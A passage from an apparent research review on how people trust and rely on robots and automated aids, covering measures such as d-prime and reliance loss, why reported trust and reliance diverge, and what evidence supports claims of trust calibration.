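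| Group | Good weather | Storm | Good weather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Warnings | 19% | 50% | 22% |

Without warnings, people hardly changed their behaviour in the storm, although the screen always showed the drone's reliability. The warnings clearly changed what people did, but they may not have improved anyone's judgement of the drone. A warning appeared only after repeated wrong choices, so a person could improve by doing the opposite whenever one appeared.

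The test also counts small and large errors equally. Inspecting by hand in good weather lowered the expected success rate by five percentage points (from 88% to 83%), while using the drone in a storm lowered it by 29 (from 79% to 50%). And the test uses average success rates, so a person who is unusually bad at spotting potholes might be right to use the drone even in a storm.

A reported d-prime needs a clear label, as a related experiment by the same researchers shows. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, analysed 116 people whose drone dropped from 90% to 50% reliability. In the storm, people who got a written warning inspected 63% of places by hand, while those who got no warning inspected 22%. Average d-prime was 0.92 with the written warning and 0.38 without. This d-prime measures how well the person and drone together told potholes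 from undamaged road, not how well people told the drone's good answers from its bad ones, which is what Eli's d-prime measures for the picking robot.

Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may use automation for reasons other than accuracy, such as saving time or effort. They suggest replacing the two success rates with the expected value of each choice, which would make their test a version of the threshold rule.

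### Separating how often people rely from when they rely

The usual error rates can lead to contradictory advice. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which people helped by an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more often. Yet most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong recommendations. Researchers call this over-reliance and would normally try to fix it by making people follow the AI less.

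Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people rely from how well they choose the cases. They define the reliance level as the share of cases in which a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into two parts:

- reliance loss, the part due to relying too often or too rarely
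- discrimination loss, the part due to relying on the wrong cases

To find the first part, they calculate the best result that anyone could get with the same reliance level as the person. The picking robot has no competing recommendations, but the same arithmetic works for letting picks run. Suppose that Dana can tell boxes from bags but lets 80% of each run:

| Policy | Loss over 100 picks |
|---|---|
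| Best use of the difference between boxes and bags | 9.5L |
| Best policy that lets exactly 80 picks run | 15.8L |
| Dana | 19L |

The middle policy lets all 50 boxes and 30 of the bags run. Dana's reliance loss is 15.8L − 9.5L = 6.3L, and the discrimination loss is 19L − 15.8L = 3.2L. About two thirds of the avoidable loss comes from letting too many picks run, even though Dana's reliance rate equals the robot's reliability.

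Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most the information could be worth. Someone who can't tell boxes from bags does best by stepping in every time, at a loss of 15L, so the information is worth 5.5L here. Dana's total shortfall of 9.5L is larger, so Dana did worse than someone who stepped in every time.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments on AI advice, none of which used a robot. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI was overall would probably not have helped much, while a clue about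 which answers were doubtful might have.

In another experiment, people guessed whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also considering the person's opinion. Such an experiment gives people almost no chance to show that they can choose well between the AI's answers and their own. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, so asking people to think first may improve how often they rely on the AI without improving their choice of when to rely on it.

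The ideal result depends on what information the researcher includes. Eli's loss was 5L, which beats the supposed best of 9.5L, so Eli must have noticed something besides the type of item. A researcher who recorded only "box" or "bag" would have set the standard too low. Complex cases such as written reviews create the opposite problem. If every review is different, the ideal decision-maker can appear to have known the answers in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated a second, lower standard by grouping similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

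Discrimination loss may arise because a person misjudges when the AI is likely to be right or when they themselves are, and the framework doesn't separate these causes. The framework also applies only to choices between two options, so the researcher has to extend the calculation if a worker can slow the robot down or guide its arm instead of stopping it.

### Costs, rare failures and skill

The threshold is accurate only if the costs used to calculate it are accurate. If the worst outcome is an item left in the tote, stepping in might cost half as much as a failure, and the threshold for a worker who succeeds 95% of the time is 45%. If the robot may crush something valuable, stepping in might cost a hundredth as much as a failure, and the threshold for the same worker is 94%. Letting a robot that is 80% reliable run is therefore right in the first case and wrong in the second.

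Experimenters can set the weight of each outcome by awarding points, but participants may care about other things, such as finishing early. In a real workplace, the manager and the worker may disagree about how bad a delay is. A researcher who doesn't know the weights can report the range of weights for which a worker's behaviour would make sense.

A robot that works well also rarely fails, so over-reliance rates are uncertain. Eli stopped 18 of 20 failures, which is consistent with a long-run stopping rate between about 70% and 97%. If the robot succeeded 98% of the time, 100 picks would include about two failures. With only two, the measured over-reliance rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researcher would need about 1,000 picks to observe 20 failures. Adding artificial failures saves time but changes how often people should step in, so the results may not apply to the original robot.

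Finally, good scores may come from skill at the task rather than good judgement about the machine. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from intact ones on a screen, without a robot. Working alone, the students had an average d-prime of about 1.8. They then got help from an aid whose own d-prime was either 2.6 or 1.05, and half of them learned after each decision whether they had been right:

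| Aid's d-prime | Students with aid, feedback | Students with aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid scored 2.0 and students with the weaker one scored 1.6. The first group would have scored 2.6 by just following their aid, so they relied on it too little. The second group did worse than they had alone, so they relied on their aid too much. A researcher who saw only the combined scores could credit the first group with good reliance, even though much of its score came from the students' own eyesight. Researchers therefore also have to measure how well the person and the machine each do alone.

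## Why do reported trust and reliance often diverge?

Suppose a company gives its warehouse workers a trust questionnaire and counts how often each worker stops the picking robot. If trust guides reliance, as Lee and See argue, workers with higher scores should stop the robot less often. Studies that measure both usually find only a weak relationship. Some of the divergence is real, because people have reasons other than trust for using or not using a machine. The rest comes from how researchers measure trust and reliance.

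### The correlation across people

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance on automation, which Patton calls dependence. Reliance meant agreeing with the automation or switching it on. The weighted mean correlation was 0.15 (given as 0.13 later in the dissertation), so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

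The 25 correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes come from small groups. The 0.71 comes from six people (95% confidence interval about −0.24 to 0.97), and the −0.23 comes from 18 people (about −0.63 to 0.27). Chance probably doesn't explain the whole range, though, because two larger groups had correlations of −0.22 (98 people) and 0.45 (72 people), which are too far apart to be estimates of the same number.

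The average also draws on fewer people than the list suggests. The 25 correlations come from ten papers, and several papers contribute more than one correlation from what seem to be the same participants. A paper by Chien and colleagues contributes five. Weighting every correlation by its number of participants gives a mean of 0.16 with that paper and 0.10 without it.

Few if any of these studies used a robot, because Patton searched for research on automation in general. The list includes Lee and Moray's work with a simulated pasteurisation plant and Wiczorek and Meyer's on-screen sorting task. People might behave differently around a machine that can physically injure them.

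Patton suggests that how much people watch automation may be a better behavioural measure of trust than how much they rely on it. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average is based on three correlations from two papers, one with 35 people and the other with six. It excludes a study in which people had to take a deliberate step to see more information, where the correlation was positive (0.35).

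Patton and Wickens (2024) also call the correlation across people "quite low" in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. The ratio depends on how points on a trust scale compare with percentages of decisions, but trust and reliance moved in the same direction. So a company that makes its robot more reliable can expect both to rise, even if trust ratings are a poor guide to which workers will rely on it most.

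### When reliance changes and trust does not

In one recent experiment, people's reliance on an automated aid followed its reliability, while their trust stayed flat. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. The experiment was online and involved no robot. The colours were split 51 to 49, so the task was hard. People gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of ten percentage points.

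The researchers recruited 139 people and analysed 80, after excluding those whose first answers were close to guessing. Every ten pictures, people used a slider to rate their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system". These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or over time. Reliance was the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. It rose by about two percentage points per step in the group whose aid improved, and fell by about three in the other group. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

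Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. However, their measure of reliance could have changed even if nobody noticed anything about the aid. Suppose a person's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, this person switches 40% of the time if the first answer was right, and 60% of the time if it was wrong, because wrong answers tend to feel less certain. The results for 100 pictures would be:

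| Aid's reliability | Disagreements when person was right | Disagreements when person was wrong | Switches | Measured reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 15 | 14 + 9 = 23 | 46% |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

Measured reliance rises by 14 points even though the person's attitude and habits haven't changed, because a perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which is when they are most willing to change their answer. The trends in the experiment total 10 to 15 points over the five steps, so this mechanism could account for all of the change. Researchers could test this by measuring switching rates separately for right and wrong first answers.

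*Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026) found no link between trust and people's use of a robot's gestures. In the study, 106 students watched videos of an arm that pointed at one of two toy boxes. After a three-second wait, a feathered wand appeared from one of the boxes. Each student saw a human hand, a robotic hand with five fingers or a three-fingered gripper. An eye tracker recorded how long the students looked at each box during the wait.

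Students who saw the human hand or the five-fingered robotic hand looked longer at the box it had pointed to. With the robotic hand, they looked at that box for an average of 359 milliseconds and at the other for 209. With the gripper, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers measured each student's use of the cue against videos in which the arm pointed straight down. They then compared this measure with the student's answers to a trust questionnaire completed afterwards. Each extra point of trust on the seven-point scale was associated with 19 milliseconds less looking, but the 95% interval runs from about 105 milliseconds less to 68 more. The cue added between 116 and 271 milliseconds on average, depending on the hand, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

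The experiment also barely tested trust. The arm pointed to the correct box only half the time, and the students lost nothing by looking at the wrong one, so they had little reason to trust or distrust it. And a third of the students were rating a human arm.

### A maze where trust and reliance agreed

Trust and reliance matched much more closely in a pair of experiments with a virtual robot. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find the exit of an office-like maze on their computers. Before each of two rounds, people chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped in a corner far from it. It performed the same way in both rounds, but people didn't know this when they made their second choice.

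In one experiment, people could earn a $1 bonus that shrank if they were slow. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency and get out within 60 seconds to "survive". After each round, they could say that they had trusted the robot when they made their decision, that they hadn't, or that trust had played no part in it. The table shows the second round for the 90 people in each experiment who had used the robot in the first:

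| Choice in round 2 | Bonus: trusted | Bonus: did not report trust | Emergency: trusted | Emergency: did not report trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the robot | 44 | 23 | 48 | 12 |
| Went alone | 4 | 19 | 1 | 29 |

Robinette and colleagues measured the agreement between reported trust and reliance with phi, a correlation for pairs of yes-or-no answers. Phi was 0.422 with the bonus and 0.745 in the emergency, although the counts in the emergency columns give 0.73. Both correlations are far above the average of 0.15 for automation in general.

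The correlation between reported trust and reliance may be partly due to how much the robots differed. People with a good guide mostly trusted and used it, and many people with a bad guide did neither, which produces a correlation by itself. But among the 60 people in each experiment whose robot had failed, the correlation (phi) was still about 0.39 in the bonus experiment and 0.67 in the emergency experiment.

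A more likely reason for the high correlation is that the trust question was about the same decision the researchers had recorded, and people answered it after completing the round. Someone who had just followed the robot may have reasoned that they must have trusted it. If so, the correlation partly reflects people's effort to make their answers consistent with their actions.

The bonus experiment also shows why people use a robot they don't trust. After a failure, trust fell by 53%, but 42 of 60 people still chose the robot for the second round. Twenty of those 42 didn't report trusting it, and 12 of the 20 gave curiosity as their reason. Others thought even poor guidance was better than none. Only about half of all participants named money as their main motivation, so some may have been willing to accept a smaller bonus to see what the robot would do.

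In the emergency version, only about half of the participants whose robot had failed used it again. Robinette and colleagues suggest that the imagined danger made people take the risk more seriously than the bonus did. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes, because the two experiments recruited people separately and the emergency robot looked different, with waving arms and a sign.

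### Self-confidence, workload and effort

Whether a person uses a machine also depends on how well they think they could do without it. Patton describes early work by Lee and Moray and by Riley, which found that people use automation more when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Four workers at the picking robot illustrate how this could hide the effect of trust:

| Worker | Trust in robot | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Picks left to the robot |
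|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 80 | 90 | −10 | 40% |
| Gus | 80 | 60 | +20 | 80% |
| Hana | 50 | 60 | −10 | 40% |
| Ivo | 50 | 30 | +20 | 80% |

Trust affects reliance in this example, even though the correlation between them is exactly zero. Gus and Hana have the same self-confidence, but Gus trusts the robot more and leaves it twice as many picks. Across the whole group, the workers who trust the robot more also happen to be more confident in themselves, which lowers their reliance and cancels out the effect of trust, so a researcher who asked only about trust would miss that effect.

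Patton tested the idea in three computer-based experiments. In the first, which simulated warehouse management alongside another task, people used the automation more when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence by a larger margin. Making the work harder did not change how much they used it, but it didn't lower their self-confidence either. In the second, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, use depended on how demanding people felt the work was and on changes in the margin between trust and self-confidence.

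People with calibrated trust in a robot can still rely on it inappropriately if they misjudge their own skill. Riley found that people's confidence in themselves influenced their use of automation but was a poor guide to how well they did the task alone. A worker who judges the robot accurately but overrates their own skill may therefore step in too often.

A heavier workload can make people monitor automation less without making them trust it more. Patton reports a study by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under a heavier workload looked less at an automated task even though their trust in the automation fell. In another, by Zhang and Yang, people also looked less when they were busier, but neither their trust nor their reliance changed. Treating less monitoring as a sign of more trust would have been wrong in both studies. The evidence on workload is thin, however, because Patton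 found only three usable studies, and their results for trust and reliance did not agree.

The effort of switching a machine on, the lack of an alternative and a shortage of time can also affect reliance without affecting trust. Patton takes these factors from a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, who argue that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide. If stopping the picking robot means walking around a safety fence and restarting the whole line, workers may let it drop a few items. Moving the stop button next to them would raise the intervention rate even if their trust stayed the same.

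Information on a display can have a similar effect, as it did when Desai and colleagues showed operators the robot's confidence. The operators may simply have learned when to take over.

### Following a robot out of a smoky building

Several of these causes were present in a 2016 experiment with a physical robot. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, by Robinette, Li and colleagues, reports that all 26 participants followed a robot during a staged fire, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

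In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The robot led each volunteer to a conference room, but in the poor-guidance condition it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer was reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had originally come in through.

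The researchers also ran smaller follow-up tests, bringing the total to 42 people, most of them students. Some saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. In one version, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed its directions. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that, across all the tests, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail.

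The result for behaviour is fairly strong despite the small sample. If 26 out of 26 people follow a robot, the 95% interval for the long-run rate of following starts at about 87%. It is much less clear how this behaviour relates to trust.

Merwin and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of high reliance with low perceived trust, because people could recognise that the robot had been a bad guide. But when the experimenters asked about trust, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these participants inferred their trust from what they had just done. The answers therefore can't show how much anyone trusted the robot when they followed it.

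Many participants may not have realised they had a choice. Survey answers showed that many hadn't noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues define trust in terms of a choice that puts a person at risk, so someone who sees only one way out isn't deciding to trust anything. They write that it is "open to debate" whether trust was involved.

Other participants did not feel at risk. Some assumed the smoke was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but didn't think they were in immediate danger. This is hard to avoid because ethics rules prevent researchers from putting people in a real fire.

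Authority and time pressure may also explain why reported trust and reliance diverge. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" in the rush of the emergency. Wagner and colleagues add that people in emergencies tend to become passive and accept most instructions. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) wondered whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. If people would follow almost anyone who pointed to a door, the experiment is better evidence of how people behave in emergencies than of how they respond to robots.

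Calling the result overtrust is also a problem, because a hidden person controlled the robot, so it had no reliability of its own at finding exits. Getting lost on the way to a conference room is some evidence that a robot will be bad at evacuations, but nobody had measured how strong that evidence was. In the main experiment the robot pointed towards an actual exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. The follow-up with the dark room is better evidence of over-reliance, since a safer way out was available and most people didn't take it.

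*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by the same experimenters, still says that their earlier work demonstrated a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots, but acknowledges that this work left many factors unexplored.

Wagner and colleagues report that in a virtual version of the same scenario, far fewer people followed the robot after it had taken a roundabout route to the meeting room. The virtual robot asked people whether they wanted its guidance, which reminded them that they could refuse, while the robot in the real hallway just pointed. The smoke and the robot's physical presence also differed between the two versions, so any of these three differences could explain why the robot's failure mattered on screen but not in the building.

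People can also go along with a robot they suspect is dangerous. Wagner and colleagues describe a separate study in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked people to let it in. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in. Politeness, curiosity or doubt about the danger could each explain this better than trust.

### Mismatched questions and ratings at the wrong time

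Trust and reliance can also appear unrelated because the researcher asked about one thing and observed another. Suppose a worker rates their general trust in the picking robot at 75 out of 100 but knows that it struggles with floppy bags. During a shift of mostly bags, this worker may stop the robot constantly despite the high rating. Asking how much the worker trusted it with bags would have predicted the stops.

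The studies with the strongest and weakest relationships between reported trust and reliance asked different kinds of questions. In the maze study, people said whether they had trusted the robot in one particular decision. In the pointing study, participants answered a questionnaire that included an item about harmful outcomes, and the researchers compared the total score with how long participants looked at a box. Trust questionnaires also often include items about qualities irrelevant to the task, which weaken the relationship further. The two studies differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from them how much of the contrast comes from the questions.

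If researchers try to fix the problem by always asking about the specific decision, the timing of the question matters more. A worker who answers after letting a pick run may be justifying that choice. If the worker answers first, the question may change what they do, because saying "I don't trust it with this bag" makes it awkward to then leave the robot alone. Researchers can test for an order effect by asking half of the participants before the decision and half afterwards.

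A rating can also come too late to reflect people's state of mind while they were working, for example at the end of a shift that began badly and ended well. In Patton's experiment with hostile ships, people rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the ratings could be compared with their overall use of the automation but not with changes in use between difficulty levels.

### Restricted range and noisy choices

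Reported trust can correlate with reliance only if people differ in both. In the evacuation experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, so no questionnaire could have correlated with following it, however accurately it measured trust. Less extreme cases are more common, such as the emergency maze, where 29 of the 30 people with a good guide used it again. The correlation within that group depends almost entirely on the one person who didn't.

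The same thing happens when everyone in a study has a similar level of trust. If researchers select a narrower range of people by their trust, and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation becomes:

restricted correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full population, and u is the standard deviation of trust in the sample divided by that in the population. Suppose the correlation among all warehouse workers is 0.5, but the study includes only volunteers who like robots, and the standard deviation of their trust is half as large. The correlation among the volunteers would be about 0.28.

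Random variation in the measures also weakens a correlation, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. A worker who lets one pick run may have been distracted, and might have stopped an identical pick a minute later. The formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of reliance measure)

The consistency of a measure is the correlation between two equally good measurements of the same people. It often reaches 0.9 for good questionnaires but can be much lower for a single yes-or-no choice.

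Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, the questionnaire's consistency is 0.9, and that of a single choice is 0.3. The researcher should expect to observe:

0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.26

The true relationship between trust and reliance accounts for 25% of the differences between people, but the observed one accounts for only about 7%. Asking more questions about trust would barely help, since even a perfect questionnaire would raise the observed correlation only to 0.27. Observing more choices would help much more. The consistency of their average grows with the number of choices in the same way that Cronbach's alpha grows with the number of items, so the average of ten such choices would have a consistency of about 0.81, and the expected correlation would rise to 0.43.

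Attenuation probably can't explain all of the weak relationship in Patton's review. If consistency were 0.9 for the trust measures and only 0.3 for the reliance measures in every study, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of about 0.29, which is still modest. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the consistency of the reliance measures would have to be only about 0.1. Many automation studies record dozens or hundreds of decisions per person, so their reliance measures are probably more consistent than that. Real causes such as self-confidence must account for much of the remaining gap.

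Researchers also need to estimate how consistent each measure is before correcting a correlation in this way. Dividing by a small, uncertain number can make a weak correlation look strong, and sometimes gives a correlation above 1, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. In the maze, people's choices may have influenced their trust answers, so the observed correlation could be too high rather than too low.

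### Differences between people and changes within a person

A weak correlation across people doesn't mean that a given person's reliance ignores their trust. Suppose an engineer improves the picking robot between two weeks, and three workers respond as follows:

| Worker | Trust, week 1 | Picks left alone, week 1 | Trust, week 2 | Picks left alone, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 40 | 80% | 60 | 90% |
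| Kit | 60 | 70% | 80 | 80% |
| Lou | 80 | 60% | 100 | 70% |

Suppose three workers report their trust in a robot in each of two weeks. From the first week to the second, each worker's trust rises by 20 points and each leaves the robot alone on 10% more of its picks, so trust and reliance rise together within each person. But in either week, the workers who trust the robot most rely on it least, and the correlation across workers is −1. A worker with low trust may be too busy to step in, while one with high trust may have time to check everything. Combining all six pairs of numbers gives a correlation of −0.45, which describes neither the differences between the workers nor the change in any of them.

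The example matches the pattern in Patton and Wickens's review, where trust rose twice as fast as reliance when reliability improved, while people with more trust did not necessarily rely more. Both findings can be true because the first concerns the effect of changing reliability and the second concerns differences between people. On present evidence, a trust questionnaire is a poor way for a manager to predict which workers will overuse the robot, because that requires a correlation between trust and reliance across people. A robot that adjusts its behaviour when a worker's trust seems to drop depends on how trust and reliance change together within that worker.

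Even when both measures rise within a person, trust may not have caused the extra reliance. Workers who see the robot drop fewer items may trust it more and also have fewer reasons to step in. Patton cites three studies in which changes in trust seemed to explain part of the effect of reliability on reliance. In the flight task by Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, this held for compliance but not for reliance in the narrow sense, so trust's role may depend on the behaviour.

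Group averages can't show whether trust and reliance are linked within individuals. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, average trust stayed level, but that could mean either that nobody's trust changed or that it rose for some people and fell for others. If the people whose trust fell also switched to the aid's answer less often, trust and reliance would be closely linked within each person even though the group averages showed no link. Holland's team plans to model individual differences in trust and self-confidence, which could distinguish the two possibilities.

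## Which measure does a claim of calibration need?

Trust and reliance can change separately, so evidence about one doesn't establish much about the other. Suppose a company programs its picking robot to explain each pick, and then announces that workers' trust is better calibrated. The company could mean any of these five claims:

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
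|---|---|---|
| People trust the robot more | Answers to the same trust questions from comparable people with and without the explanations | Ratings stay level or fall |
| People know how reliable it is | Estimates of its success rate, and its measured success rate on the same task | Estimates miss the measured rate by more than its margin of error |
| Their trust follows changes in reliability | Ratings or estimates from the same people at two or more levels of reliability | Answers stay flat or move the wrong way |
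| They rely on it at the right times | Decisions on individual attempts, the outcome of each attempt, and the costs of both kinds of error | People would lose less by always stepping in or never stepping in |
| The team performs better or more safely | Joint results with and without the explanations, and results for the person and the robot working alone | Joint results don't improve, or accidents increase |

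### What each claim requires

A questionnaire is enough to show that people trust a robot more. Hunt (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a computer game in which they fought a fire alongside a robot that declined to help immediately. Trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time if the robot did. To find out whether the recovered trust was deserved, a researcher would also need to know how often the robot was right to refuse.

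To claim that people know how reliable the picking robot is, the company needs their estimates of its success rate and a test of the robot on the same mix of items. If the robot succeeds on 180 of 200 test picks, its long-run success rate is probably between 85% and 93%. An estimate of 88% is consistent with the claim, but one of 70% is not. The company should check individual estimates as well as the average, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the average.

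A study can show that trust follows reliability only if the robot's reliability varies. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the most common way to study appropriate trust was to vary a system's trustworthiness and compare people's self-reported trust at each level. One study they reviewed used reliability levels of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. This kind of comparison tests the direction in which trust changes, not the level of trust. A small study that finds no significant change in trust doesn't refute the claim, because trust could have changed by too little for the study to detect.

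For reliance, an overall intervention rate isn't enough. The researcher needs to know how each attempt would have ended, including those that people stopped.

Claims about team performance also need a comparison with the robot working alone. In the tunnel exploration study by Jiang and colleagues, seven novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, compared with 4.2 for seven people with intermediate experience. Yet the novices' interventions led to worse results than those of experienced people, and in some scenarios worse than the robot achieved by itself, which could not have been learned from the novices' confidence ratings alone.

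A team can also do better simply because it has a better robot. Conlon and colleagues found that simulated robots failed significantly less often in automatic mode when the researchers hadn't degraded them. We can learn little from this about whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

Safety claims are especially hard to support because serious accidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without an injury. It could count near misses instead, but only if near misses predict injuries.

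Better reliance doesn't always improve the team's results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high. The decisions did not improve, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

### A classifier that asks for help

Researchers have used the term "trust calibration" for studies with very different evidence. Three recent examples, none of which used a robot, show how much a claim of calibration depends on what the researchers measured.

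In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people label photographs with an image classifier, a program that recognises objects such as birds and trucks. The classifier was named on screen after the film robots R2D2 or Wall-E. Each person worked with two versions. Both labelled 80% of images correctly, but one was much better at detecting when its own label was likely to be wrong.

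For each image, the screen showed either a request for help or a message that the classifier needed none. People had five seconds to decide whether to enter a label themselves. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in the classifier based on the whole session so far.

In the first round, eight people reported about 34% more trust in the self-assessing version. This increase alone is consistent with either inflated or corrected trust. If points on the trust scale correspond to percentages of correct labels, a rise in average trust from 56 to 75 out of 100 would bring it closer to the classifier's 80% accuracy. A rise from 70 to 94 would take it from ten points too low to 14 points too high.

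The results for reliance are more informative. With 80% accuracy, each session of 50 images contained about 40 correct labels and ten wrong ones, so the reported averages can be converted to rates:

| First round | Ordinary version | Self-assessing version |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers | 9.37 of 40 (23%) | 4.1 of 40 (10%) |
| Wrong labels that people let through | 4.75 of 10 (48%) | 2.37 of 10 (24%) |
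| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Both under-reliance and over-reliance fell by about half. If people had only become more willing to leave the classifier alone, they would have let more wrong labels through. The d-prime calculated from these average rates rises from about 0.8 to 2.0, so people got better at choosing when to step in.

The improvement in team accuracy adds little further evidence. If people always entered the right label when they took over, the only errors left would be the wrong labels they let through. That would give team accuracies of 90.5% and 95.3%, almost exactly the reported figures.

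It is less clear that people's trust became better calibrated. The self-assessing classifier requested help at better times, so someone who obeyed every message would have made fewer errors without learning anything about its accuracy. The extra trust may still have been reasonable, because a classifier that can identify its likely mistakes is more useful than one that can't. To test calibration, the researchers could have asked people how many labels out of 50 they expected to be right, overall and when the classifier reported that it needed no help.

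The second round, also with eight people, used a different method to determine when the classifier asked for help. In the first round, it asked when its confidence fell below a threshold, which moved by five points when people ignored a request or stepped in without one. In the second, a program trained on the first round's data determined when to ask from the classifier's confidence and a prediction of the person's trust. This time trust was about 52% higher with the self-assessing version. Over-reliance and under-reliance again fell significantly, and team performance improved.

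Finding the same pattern twice makes it less likely to be due to chance. But the researchers changed the method between rounds, and groups of eight are too small to determine why trust rose more in the second round. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory that ran the study, and all had experience with AI. Both rounds also used a single level of accuracy, so neither can show whether people would have trusted a less accurate classifier less.

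Warmsley and colleagues say they were not trying simply to inflate trust, which could cause over-reliance in later tasks. They describe the increase in trust as a byproduct of calibration. Their data support a claim of better reliance during the task. They would need another session, perhaps with a classifier that had become less accurate, to show that the higher trust did no harm later.

### People's judgments of their own calibration

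*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) used only a questionnaire, in which 342 people in South Korea each rated one AI system of their choice that they had used. The questionnaire didn't record what kind of system each person rated, so nobody could later check how well those systems worked.

People who reported more trust also agreed more strongly that their trust matched the system's performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect relationship). People who agreed more strongly also reported relying on the system more (0.60).

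Real calibration would not generally rise with trust. Among users of an unreliable system, those who trust it most would be the worst calibrated. The paper acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in that trust, even when it is excessive. It also states that the results don't establish whether anyone's trust or reliance was objectively appropriate.

The study therefore supports none of the five claims in the table. It shows how people's opinions of a system relate to their opinions of their own trust, which may help in designing a questionnaire.

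### Telling people about a model's limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of an AI system that detects skin cancer, compared people's answers with the system's performance. The 418 participants received different introductions to the system before rating its predictions. One group saw no example predictions. Another saw one confident and one unconfident prediction, and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. Three other groups saw examples without this warning.

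Average trust during the task was 73 out of 100 in the group that was warned about the system's limitations and 67 in the group without examples, although such a warning might be expected to lower trust. The warned group also estimated the system's accuracy about six points higher. They may have appreciated being told about the limitations, or they may have understood the display better because they had also seen examples.

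It is unclear whether these six points brought trust closer to the right level. In both groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy people had experienced. The distance between people's trust and the robot's performance differed significantly between the groups on only three of six performance indicators, and the paper calls the differences inconsistent.

The study had some good features for testing people's knowledge of a system. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses in advance and paid a bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy, so nobody could earn more just by reporting high trust. The researchers expected calibration to improve over the 15 images but found no evidence that it did. This is unsurprising, because participants could judge each prediction from the scores and images on the screen but were never told the correct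 diagnosis.

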